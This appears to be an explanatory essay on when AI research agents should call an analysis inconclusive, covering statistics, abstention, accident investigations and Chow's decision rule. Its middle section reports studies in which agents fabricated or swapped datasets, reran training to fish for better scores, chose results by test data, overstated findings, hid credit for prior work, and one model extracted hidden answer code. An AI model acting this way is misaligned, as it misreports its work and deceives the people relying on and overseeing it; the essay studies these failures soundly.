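# When an AI system should report an analysis as inconclusive

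## What an inconclusive report is and what it is not

An inconclusive report is the write-up of an analysis whose evidence does not settle the question. Crash investigators, forensic examiners and medical researchers sometimes write such reports. AI models now do much of the same kind of work. A research agent is an AI model that plans an analysis, writes and runs the code, reads the results and writes the report with little or no human help. Like a human analyst, it must then decide how strong a claim the results support.

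### Four verdicts on one question

Suppose an online shop tries out a new checkout page. For a month a random half of the visitors get the new page, the other half get the old one, and the owner asks an analyst whether the new page raises sales. The analysis produces numbers. The verdict is a separate thing, namely the answer that the analyst gives the owner on the strength of those numbers. Roughly four verdicts are available:

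- A supported conclusion: "The new page raises sales." The gain is well beyond what chance would produce, and the analyst has looked for other explanations and found none that would account for it.
- A qualified conclusion: "The new page probably raises sales, but the test ran over a holiday, and ordinary shoppers may behave differently." The owner gets an answer, together with a statement of how weak or uncertain its support is.
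- A finding of no effect: "If the new page changes sales at all, the change is too small to matter to you." This is a positive claim and needs evidence of its own, which in practice means enough visitors that a worthwhile gain would have shown up.
- An inconclusive report: "These data fit a useful gain, and they also fit a small loss, so the question stays open."

An inconclusive report can still contain findings that help people plan. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) presents a test for AI investigators built from official accident and defect files. An investigator that leaves a case open must write down what the evidence establishes, what is missing, and a provisional assessment. For the shop, such a report might state that the test ran correctly but too few people reached the checkout, that another six weeks of traffic would probably settle the question, and that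 a large loss already looks unlikely.

AI models seem especially prone to overlook "no effect" as a possible finding. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the puzzles behind recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. Human authors had predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model predicted it much less often. In 90.6% of the papers where the authors had predicted no effect, no model did. Hypotheses come before any data, so the result does not show how models word their conclusions. But an agent that never considers "no effect" as a possible answer is unlikely to plan a test large enough to establish it.

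### From prompt to report

A research agent starts from a prompt, usually a question in ordinary language plus some files. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) describes a typical workflow in which the agent inspects the data, works out what transformations the data need, runs code or database queries, examines the results and continues from there. The software companies Snowflake and Databricks both offer such agents. *DA-Studio* (2026) presents a system that runs the code in an isolated workspace, lets the user watch and edit the steps, and exports the finished report as a PDF.

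For the shop, the agent would open the visitor log and the order file and match orders to visitors. It would hit an error because the two files use different date formats, fix it, and run the code again. Then it would compare the two groups and write a page of text. It would also make choices the owner never asked about, such as whether a refunded order counts as a sale and what to do with people who saw both pages.

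*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the questions behind published machine learning findings, without the experimental design or the answer. One question was how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long input. (It is highest when the information is at the start or end, and lowest in the middle.) The agents had to design the experiment, run it and draw the conclusion themselves. Most of their failures came from planning the research and forming the conclusion, and fewer came from writing or running the code. The agents ran on 2025 models such as GPT-5, so their scores are out of date. The pattern of failures will probably last longer, because an agent forms its verdict after all the code has run, when a mistake produces no error message.

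### Estimates, intervals and p-values

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) describes a toy experiment in which two agents analyzed the same US health survey. One was told to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other was told to find no correlation. Both had to use defensible methods, and both reported the result they had been told to find.

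The first agent reported that each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre goes with a depression score 0.045 points lower, on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. This estimate is the effect size that best fits the data under the assumptions of the analysis. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.068 points lower to 0.023 points lower. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains such an interval as the range of effect sizes that are more compatible with the data than those outside it. The "95%" describes how the method performs over the long run. Across many valid studies, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true effect.

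The first agent's p-value was 0.0006. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from what a hypothesis predicts as the one observed, if that hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were true. The hypothesis is usually that the effect is zero, and by convention analysts call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less. One of the other assumptions, as Greenland and colleagues stress, is that nobody picked the analysis for its result. The first agent's instructions broke that assumption, so its 0.0006 is much weaker evidence than the same figure from an analysis fixed in advance.

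The second agent got an estimate of almost exactly zero, with a p-value of 0.855, and reported no evidence of an association. In the first agent's units, its interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher. That range includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis does not rule out the small effect that the first one found. The two verdicts do conflict, and Fa and Culjak present the outputs as conflicting conclusions, but the estimates are compatible.

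Training in statistics only partly protects against misreading such figures. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent errors in every group, including researchers, statisticians and people who teach research methods. A common error was mistaking the p-value for the probability that the hypothesis is true.

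Calibration is the match between how sure someone claims to be and how often they are right. A well-calibrated analyst who says "80% sure" on a hundred occasions is right on about eighty of them.

### Refusals, failed runs and non-significant results

An agent reports an analysis as inconclusive in response to the evidence, so it has to do the work first. Readers can easily mistake such a report for a refusal, which is a response to the request and can come before the agent opens any files. Researchers use "abstention" as the general term for giving no answer, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) considers three causes of it: the question is ambiguous, the answer lies beyond what the model knows, or answering would compromise safety or some other human value. Only the last of these is a refusal in the ordinary sense.

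However, the different kinds of abstention overlap inside the models. In a small open model, Qwen3-4B, Itai and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity for each of the three causes of abstention. Adding a pattern made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Changing the pattern for one cause also shifted abstention for the others. Training a model to refuse harmful requests might therefore also make it more likely to declare questions open. This is a guess, because the experiment used short questions and instructions, with no data analysis.

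A failed run is also different from an inconclusive one. If the shop's order file never loaded, the agent has learned nothing about the checkout page and should report that the analysis did not happen. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) makes this distinction when it calls a malformed or incomplete output "a delivery failure, not a science failure". *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) asks for five labels in an agent's records: usable evidence, a completed search that found nothing, unavailable instruments, restricted access, and a failure to collect the data. Its example is an empty error log, which doesn't show that a machine is healthy if the system that fills the log was down.

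A crash at least leaves a trace, but an agent may also conceal a failure. The fabrication label in *BixBench3* (2026), a set of test tasks in computational biology, covers results that an agent invents to hide a failed or incomplete analysis. More often, perhaps, the agent does not notice the failure. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines 580 runs in which the data-analysis agent DS-STAR scored zero. In 405 of them, the agent delivered normal-looking but wrong results without reporting any failure. One task was to set two top-five rankings side by side, but the agent paired every row of one with every row of the other and returned a well-formed table of 25 rows. An agent that does not notice such a failure will go on to choose among the four verdicts without grounds for any of them.

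The third confusion, which has the longest history, is to conclude from a p-value above 0.05 that there is no effect. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) calls this the most dangerous error in reading clinical trials, and quotes the statistician Frank Harrell's summary of a study too small to answer its question: "The money was spent." A test of the checkout page on forty visitors would almost certainly give a non-significant result, whatever the page does to sales. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of "null results"*, found the same error in large projects that repeat published studies. Some of these projects had counted a replication as successful when both the original result and the repeat were non-significant, which anyone can virtually always achieve by keeping the samples small enough.

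*Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) coded 599 articles from ten journals. It estimates that 76% to 85% of psychology articles that discuss a non-significant result treat it as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% raise the possibility that the effect exists and the study missed it. The coding was strict and counted phrases like "the groups were similar" as errors. An author could defend such a phrase by naming an effect size too small to matter and showing that the data exclude anything larger, but none of the 599 articles specified such a size. Language models learn from published writing, so in psychology at least, their training data contains far more bad examples than good ones.

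### Two mistakes and who pays for them

An analyst can go wrong by concluding too much or too little. Overclaiming means presenting a claim as established when the evidence only suggests it or does not support it. This mostly harms people who act on the report, such as a shop owner who pays developers to roll out a page that does nothing, or a patient whose doctor trusted a weak trial. It also harms other researchers. Fa and Culjak argue that agents have made plausible analyses so easy to produce that they could overwhelm the people who check them, and that the unchecked claims then make reliable findings even harder to identify in the scientific literature.

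The opposite mistake is to withhold a conclusion that the data support. This harms the person who asked the question, who gathered the data and got nothing usable from it, and anyone who would have gained from an earlier decision. The harm is harder to see, because nobody records the sales that a better page would have brought in. Itai and colleagues measure the mistake as an over-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions that a model doesn't answer.

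AI models sometimes answer "Unknown" when they partly know the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment in which models could choose between two answers and "Unknown". The experimenters took the questions on which models had chosen "Unknown", removed that option and asked again. The models now got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. When asked to explain why they had abstained, they said the question was unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases. Still, an answer that is wrong one time in three is not always useful, and "Unknown" might have been the better reply for a high-stakes decision.

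An agent can avoid overclaiming by calling every analysis inconclusive, or avoid withholding warranted conclusions by always drawing one. We therefore learn very little about an agent's judgement by counting only one of these mistakes.

### When "undetermined" is the right answer

A good investigation can end without a conclusion. On March 3, 1991, United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, crashed on approach to Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people aboard. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates civil aviation accidents, spent 21 months investigating and reported in December 1992 that it "could not identify conclusive evidence" to explain the crash. It named the two most likely explanations, a malfunction in the system that controls the aircraft's direction and an unusually severe atmospheric disturbance.

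A second 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people, and the crew of a third had control trouble in 1996 but landed safely. With three events to compare and extensive tests of the part that moves the rudder, the NTSB concluded in 1999 that a rudder malfunction was the most likely cause of all three. It later revised its report on flight 585 to match.

737s kept flying with the same rudder part after the open verdict, and one could object to the verdict for that reason. But the evidence in 1992 did not single out the rudder, and a confident finding of bad weather would have been worse because it would have given investigators a reason to stop looking at the controls. The NTSB kept both possible causes on record, which made the case easy to reopen.

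An inconclusive report can also firmly establish what happened without establishing why. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* of July 2024 covers a small Cirrus aeroplane that lost power over Hutchinson, Minnesota, in 2022. Recorded data showed the fuel flow rising to 23.7 gallons an hour as the pilot added power, then dropping below 13, compared with 38 on the first take-off that day. Investigators ran the engine twice and it worked. The manufacturer tested the fuel valve in the position where investigators had found it and saw no appreciable change in flow. Nobody could establish how much fuel had been on board, because the crash had damaged a tank. Nor could anyone establish whether a valve shaft had broken in the accident or during the rescue. The official cause is a reduction in fuel flow and a partial loss of power "for reasons that could not be determined".

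Investigations of large-aircraft accidents rarely end without a determined cause. When the NTSB revised its finding on flight 585 in 2001, only three other large-aircraft accidents in its 34-year history still had none. Inconclusive findings are common elsewhere. Of the 142 NTSB aviation files that Bi and colleagues kept for their collection, 123 leave the cause undetermined. They selected those files, so the figure is not a rate for all accidents, but an investigator who named a cause for every file would go beyond the official finding in most of them.

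How should a research agent decide whether a finished analysis supports a firm conclusion, a qualified one, a finding of no effect, or no conclusion yet? How can people check that decision and train models to make it well?

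## How AI research agents overstate their findings

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, research agents often got this decision wrong, mostly by claiming too much. Their overclaims fall into four kinds. In the test of the online shop's checkout page, they would look like this:

- Invented results: The agent reports a 4% rise in sales that it never measured, or that it measured on data it had made up.
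- Selective reporting: The agent counts sales in twelve different ways, finds a rise in one of them and reports only that one.
- Correct numbers with an inflated verdict: The interval runs from a small loss to a useful gain, and the agent writes that the new page raises sales.
- A failed attempt presented as a finding: The test breaks off after forty visitors, and the agent writes that checkout design makes no difference to sales.

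An agent that is allowed to report an analysis as inconclusive has a truthful alternative to overstating its conclusion or presenting a failure as a finding. This option does much less to prevent fabrication and selective reporting, because in those cases the agent has misdescribed its own work, and a more cautious conclusion would not correct the description.

### Invented results

*FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) defines fabrication as a paper describing a method that the code does not implement, or reporting results that differ from those the code produces. This definition is helpful because it does not depend on an agent's motives, which are hard to establish.

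In May 2026, the journal *Science* reported on a conference talk by Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The talk was about Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine learning research from the idea to the finished paper. According to the report, which Library Learning Space reposted, both systems had made up data and had run experiments several times but reported only the best outcome. NDTV reported that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected.

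*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), the research behind the talk, describes something less deliberate. The researchers built a new puzzle so that it couldn't have been in any model's training data. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule (for instance, exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape) decides whether the right label is "accept" or "reject". They then flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data without telling the systems. Even a program that applied the rule perfectly would disagree with the flipped labels, so a legitimate score could hardly exceed 80% or 70%, respectively.

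The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its twenty runs and 97% in a fourth. In those four runs and one other, it had reduced the dataset or generated a new one, even though its prompt contained a script for loading the real data. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its twenty runs and did not disclose it in either paper. In its logs, it explained the synthetic data as a way to speed up training or prototyping.

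The systems ran real code on the wrong data and sometimes reported the result as if it came from the right data. Programmers often test a script on dummy data, which is harmless as long as the dummy result stays out of the report. Luo and colleagues blame the systems' internal scoring, which seems to favour quick routes to high performance.

Agents that delegate work can also receive invented results from their subordinates. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents work on two research projects for six days each. They found five cases in which a subordinate agent had hallucinated or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subordinates, and it caught all five before the final draft.

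Letting agents report "inconclusive" would probably have prevented little of this. The AI Scientist v2 could have used the data it had and reported an ordinary score near the limit, as it did in its other runs. Agents might have less reason to cover up a crash if they could report a failed run without penalty, but none of these studies tested this.

### Selective reporting

Random variation can make a useless method look good if someone runs it often enough and keeps the best score. If scores are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the method's true mean by about one and a half points on average.

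*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that two agents overstated their findings in an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a technique for improving a trained language model, and had to beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet.

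Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%.

Fable 5 and Sol both padded their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs, and the transcripts show that both recognised the effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from different points in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measurements. Sol's write-up omitted them. Owen and Bye do not decide whether the cause was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence, but confusion seems a poor explanation for an agent that had written down what its reruns were for.

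The two systems that Luo and colleagues studied each produce several candidate experiments, and a built-in step uses a model to score them and decide which one to develop or report. The researchers took 20 projects with five candidates each, where the best candidate in training was also the best on the test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in none of 200 trials before the reversal and in 49% of trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

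Researchers are supposed to use test data once, at the end, to measure how well a finished method works on new cases. If a system uses test scores to choose what to report, the score in the paper is partly due to luck. The model that writes the paper may have no information showing that this happened.

Some of the selective reporting looks more like carelessness than an attempt to make results look good. Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the data so that one or the other came out worse. When one particular measure came first in the prompt, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it gave the worse result. The AI Scientist v2, however, did lean towards easy tests. In its research plans that named datasets, 18% of the choices were from the easiest level when the prompt listed no earlier results,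 compared with 47% when it listed the best scores so far.

Readers of the finished paper have little chance of noticing any of this. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to spot four kinds of flaw, using 200 projects for each kind, half of them flawed. They planted the rarer flaws by hand. The model was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code, though it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. A newer model would probably do better with the logs, but no reader can find a discarded run from a paper that doesn't mention it.

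The remedy for selective reporting is to disclose every run and to keep the test data away from whatever selects among the runs. The option to stop without a result was not enough in Epoch AI's experiment, where both agents submitted write-ups that implied success. The task asked for a better technique, so giving up presumably looked like failing.

### Correct numbers, inflated verdicts

The write-ups from Epoch AI's experiment would have misled a reader even without the reruns. Both agents explained their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little. They also barely acknowledged the existing methods they had built on, according to their own reasoning. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue".

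Two newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, made similar mistakes in assigning credit. GPT-6 Astra's method, which was derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO, got the highest score in the experiment. The model never mentioned SDPO in connection with this method, though it had searched the starting code for that name. The change that Fable 5.1 presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score.

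The remedy for an overstated finding depends on what the agent knew. If the agent can't tell which of its changes produced a gain, it can report the gain and say the cause is unknown. But if it knows where its idea came from and doesn't say so, calling the origin uncertain would also mislead the reader.

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues has cleaner examples, because its agents were mostly honest about their data. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with GPU time, full internet access and $3,000 of model use per project. One author from each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper like a conference submission.

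One project was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they work from. The agent had to design an alarm that uses the model's internal activity to detect this loss without knowing the correct answers. The other project was about whether one can split a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

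The reviewers rejected both papers. Viet Nguyen gave the alarm paper 1 out of 6, and David Africa gave the personality paper 2. Their reviews can be set against what the agents claimed:

| Project | The agent's claim | The reviewer's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Signals from inside the model do no better than methods that ignore its internals | The agent tried a few signals and generalised to all of them |
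| Alarm | A simpler alarm, using only the model's predictions, beats two leading methods | The agent showed this only for artificial changes in the data; the alarm did much worse on real changes, and it largely repeats published work |
| Personality | Traits correspond to distinct, repeatable changes in the weights | The agent picked five traits by hand, and the results did not extend to ten |
| Personality | Training shifts each trait as intended | The agent trained on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait, which may be circular |
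| Personality | Training on the style of harmful answers does not produce harmful behaviour | The training sets were small, and such behaviour is hard to produce even in a good test |

Nguyen mainly objected to the agent's inference, described in the review as "a huge leap". In Nguyen's experience, the signals the agent tried do not work. But the experiments supported only the claim that these particular signals had failed, and the agent concluded that no such signal could succeed.

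Nguyen praised the agent's paper for documenting every limitation, and even thought it overstated some of them. One of the agent's own AI reviewers had made almost the same criticism as Nguyen, writing that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents typically answered such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without redesigning the experiments.

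An inconclusive verdict would have suited this case. The agent could have written that six signals had failed and that the data did not show whether others would work. It already had the evidence and criticism it needed to say so. Stating uncertainty in the verdict is better than scattering caveats through the report. Africa found the personality paper "dense and heavily hedged", to the point that a reader could hardly tell what the agent had done.

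The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been harsher than a stranger would be. Two papers is also a very small sample. However, anyone can check the steps that the reviewers mainly criticized, such as generalizing from six signals to all signals.

### Failed attempts presented as findings

The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It had tested them on small datasets with methods too weak to detect a modest benefit. It then argued that no alarm of the required kind could exist, and spent much of the remaining time making a paper reporting the negative result more thorough. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five.

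This is the same mistake as reading a non-significant result as proof of no effect, but on the scale of a whole project. The agents also had plenty of warning, since the AI reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues built into the set-up never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that their study's design may have contributed. The agents had to produce a paper and had "no option to abstain", and a negative result gave them something to write about. If the alarm agent could have reported that the question was still open, it would have had less reason to turn its failures into a general claim.

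But if agents like these could report a question as inconclusive, they might do so too early. An agent that abandons its exploration after five hours might call the question inconclusive at that point, whereas the investigators of the 1991 Boeing 737 crash worked for 21 months before they reported its cause as undetermined. A user therefore needs to see what the agent tried.

Agents also present failures as successes. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have language models produce a machine learning paper from start to finish. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. One recurring problem the paper lists is overexcitement, in which models declare success even though the experiment has obviously failed. An inconclusive option might help a model that recognizes a weak result but acts as if it must report a finding, but it would not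 help a model that fails to recognize that the result is weak.

The same model can behave very differently from one task to another. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that padded its score in Epoch AI's experiment. It registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding without inventing a positive one. The work still had too little statistical power, but the researchers thought it showed good scientific ethics. They also reviewed the logs and code from their main experiments and found no misrepresented experiments in the final papers, although 7 of the 12 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected selective reporting.

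With only one run of Sol in each experiment, the cause of the difference is uncertain. A plausible explanation is that Epoch AI asked for a higher score, which an agent can get by fishing, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper, which an agent can write about a negative result. If so, the kind of overclaim depends partly on what counts as a finished product. Fa and Culjak's two agents reached opposite verdicts on vitamin D because their prompts told them to, which also suggests that the task influences the overclaim. Grading that rewards a guess over an inconclusive answer could have a similar effect during training.

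### Evidence that agents gather and do not use

An agent can report a conflict in the evidence only if it has noticed the conflict. The largest of these studies, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), examines this stage, before any write-up, in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. Some tasks mostly required following a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and observing what happens. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

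To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate a sample of traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did. In one pass, the model labelled steps as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, belief update or commitment to an answer. In the other, it linked steps, for instance when a piece of evidence contradicted a hypothesis. The model had to support every label and link with a quotation, and software checked that the quotation appeared in the trace. The researchers then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns they had defined in advance, such as a hypothesis the agent never tested.

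In 68% of traces, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it, and in 53% it made a claim it never tested. In 26%, it revised a belief because a result had refuted it. Only 7% of traces contained several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

These figures count traces in which a pattern occurs at least once, so a long run in which the agent ignores one result counts the same as a run in which it ignores many. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise, so the 74% of traces without such a revision are not all failures. Agents ignored evidence most often in the procedural tasks (82% of traces), where they also performed best. They ignored it in 60% of traces from tasks that depend on testing hypotheses, where an ignored result is more likely to matter.

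The coding seems fairly reliable. On 25 traces, human experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with the model that did the coding 95.7% of the time. But 25 traces is a small sample, and that model was also one of the three under study.

The study also offers evidence on whether a simple change to an agent's set-up could stop it from overclaiming. Ríos-García and colleagues ran each model in two scaffolds (the software that prompts a model and passes its commands to tools). Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds will not fix the models' reasoning and that developers need to train it directly.

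That conclusion may be too strong here. The two scaffolds differed mainly in how the model wrote its tool commands, and neither contained a rule about which results justify which verdict. The researchers also tried stronger help, starting an agent with part of a successful earlier run in its history. In most of the harder domains, this improved results only when the agent received nearly the whole run. But this help was for finding the right answer, and an agent might still learn to recognise that it has not found one. Experimenters can test that more directly by removing the evidence and checking whether the agent keeps its answer.

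### Newer models and fields with a checker

None of these studies measured how often agents overclaim in everyday use. Luo and colleagues examined two systems on one invented puzzle, and Epoch AI used a single human technique as its standard of comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in two of the studies, may also be unrepresentative of other models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR adds that the prompts in a test can affect how often a model cheats.

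Developers have since replaced most of these models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and even Fable 5 and Sol have successors. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the group's standard for its employees. The test measured the overall quality of the work, so it doesn't show whether the newest models overclaim less. The best hint comes from Epoch AI's earlier experiment, where GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 still oversold the novelty of their methods.

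In formal mathematics, some of these overclaims are impossible. An agent can write its proof in a language that a computer checks line by line, so a failed proof can't pass as a theorem, however confident the agent sounds. The agent can still exaggerate how new or important the theorem is, or prove a formal statement that differs from the question someone asked. In data analysis, a program can rerun the code and confirm every number, but deciding what the numbers show still takes judgement.

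## Setting how sure an answer must be

An agent that has run its analysis correctly still has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to give an answer. That depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much harm would come from leaving the question open. If the shop owner can undo a new checkout page in an afternoon, fairly weak evidence is enough to adopt it, but a hospital needs much stronger evidence before it changes a treatment.

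### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs *a*, an open question costs *c*, and a right answer costs nothing. If the agent's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering costs *a*(1 − *p*) on average. Abstaining costs *c* whatever the truth is. Answering is therefore cheaper when *a*(1 − *p*) is less than *c*, which is the same as

*p* > 1 − *c*/*a*

Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in papers of 1957 and 1970, sets how sure an agent must be by comparing how bad a wrong answer is with how bad it is to leave the question open. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the agent should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. If a wrong answer is only twice as bad, being more than 50% sure is enough.

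The agent needs to know only whether *p* is above the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which abstaining is a fifth as bad as making an error, so the threshold is 80%. Whether *p* is above 88% or above 96% then makes no difference to the decision.

An inconclusive verdict is never worthwhile if its penalty is too large compared with the penalty for an error. With two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so an inconclusive verdict can only be worthwhile if its penalty is less than half that of an error. With four possible explanations for a crash, the most likely one may have a probability of only 25%, so an inconclusive verdict can be worthwhile with a penalty of up to three quarters that of an error.

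The *p* in Chow's rule is the probability that the answer is right, given the evidence, so an agent can't get it by subtracting a p-value from 1.

### Two errors with different costs

For the shop, the two possible errors have different costs. Suppose the owner would waste $10,000 by rolling out a page that does nothing, and would lose $4,000 in sales by dropping a page that works. An inconclusive report costs $2,000, because the test has to run for longer. The expected costs then depend on how probable it is that the page raises sales:

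| Probability of an effect | Report "effect" | Report "no effect" | Report "inconclusive" | Cheapest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $7,000 | $1,200 | $2,000 | No effect |
| 50% | $5,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | Tie |
| 60% | $4,000 | $2,400 | $2,000 | Inconclusive |
| 75% | $2,500 | $3,000 | $2,000 | Inconclusive |
| 80% | $2,000 | $3,200 | $2,000 | Tie |
| 90% | $1,000 | $3,600 | $2,000 | Effect |

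The agent should report an effect if the probability of one is above 80%, no effect if it is below 50%, and an inconclusive result in between. In general, if *a* is the loss from a false "effect", *b* the loss from a false "no effect", and *c* the loss from an inconclusive report, the upper threshold is 1 − *c*/*a* and the lower one is *c*/*b*. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state the rule for any number of answers and any set of losses. The agent gives the answer with the lowest expected loss if that loss is below the loss from abstaining, and otherwise abstains.

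The middle zone shrinks as inconclusive reports become more expensive. It exists only while *c*/*b* is smaller than 1 − *c*/*a*, which works out as

*c* < *ab*/(*a* + *b*)

For the shop, the limit on the cost of an inconclusive report is 40/14 thousand dollars, or about $2,860. This is the expected cost of either firm verdict when the probability of an effect is 71%, where the better verdict's expected cost is highest. If an inconclusive report costs more than this, the agent should always choose a firm verdict, reporting an effect above 71% and no effect below. It could easily cost more for an owner who must settle on a page before the holiday season.

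The lower threshold looks odd because, at a probability of 45%, the agent would report "no effect" although the page is almost as likely to work as not. The calculation treats "no effect" as a decision to drop the page, which has a low expected cost at these prices. But a reader will take "no effect" as a finding that any effect is too small to matter. The agent could avoid this misunderstanding by writing that the page is not worth rolling out on this evidence. Alternatively, the owner could assign a higher cost to a false "no effect". For the agent to be 95% sure before reporting "no effect", that cost has to be twenty times the cost of an inconclusive report, or $40,000.

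Two agents can also read the same data correctly and reach different verdicts because their users face different costs. At a probability of 85%, the agent should report an "effect" to this owner. If a useless roll-out would cost $40,000, the upper threshold rises to 95% and the agent should report the same data as inconclusive. A reader with different costs can redo the calculation only if the report gives the probability or the estimates as well as the verdict.

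### Coverage and selective risk

Chow's rule applies to one question at a time. To judge an agent over many questions, researchers use two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions that the agent answers, and selective risk is its error rate among those answers. An agent that receives 100 questions, answers 80 and gets 4 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. The 20 unanswered questions don't count towards the risk, so an agent can usually lower its selective risk by answering only the easiest questions. El-Yaniv and Wiener named this the risk–coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010).

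Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured it for a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. They treated the network's highest output score as its confidence and had it abstain whenever this score fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold gave these results:

| Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5% |
| 97.8% | 5.7% |
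| 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 93.2% | 3.8% |
| 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 78.6% | 0.9% |

A risk–coverage curve plots such figures as error against coverage. Here, error is 6.5% at full coverage and falls as coverage decreases, steeply at first and then more gently. Skipping the least certain tenth of the photographs lowers the error rate by almost four percentage points, and skipping another tenth lowers it by less than two more. If the confidence scores were worthless, the curve would be flat, because skipping photographs at random leaves the error rate unchanged.

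At the lowest coverage in the table, the network abstains on about 21% of the photographs, and a rough estimate is that it would have labelled nearly three quarters of those correctly. A research agent that aims for very few errors will likewise leave open many questions it could have answered correctly.

### What the theory can guarantee

El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that a classifier can learn from a limited number of examples and then never make a mistake when it answers. This perfect selective classification requires that the examples contain no errors and that the true rule be among the candidate rules the classifier considers. The classifier keeps every candidate that fits all the examples and answers only where the remaining candidates agree. The true rule is always one of them, so a unanimous answer must be right.

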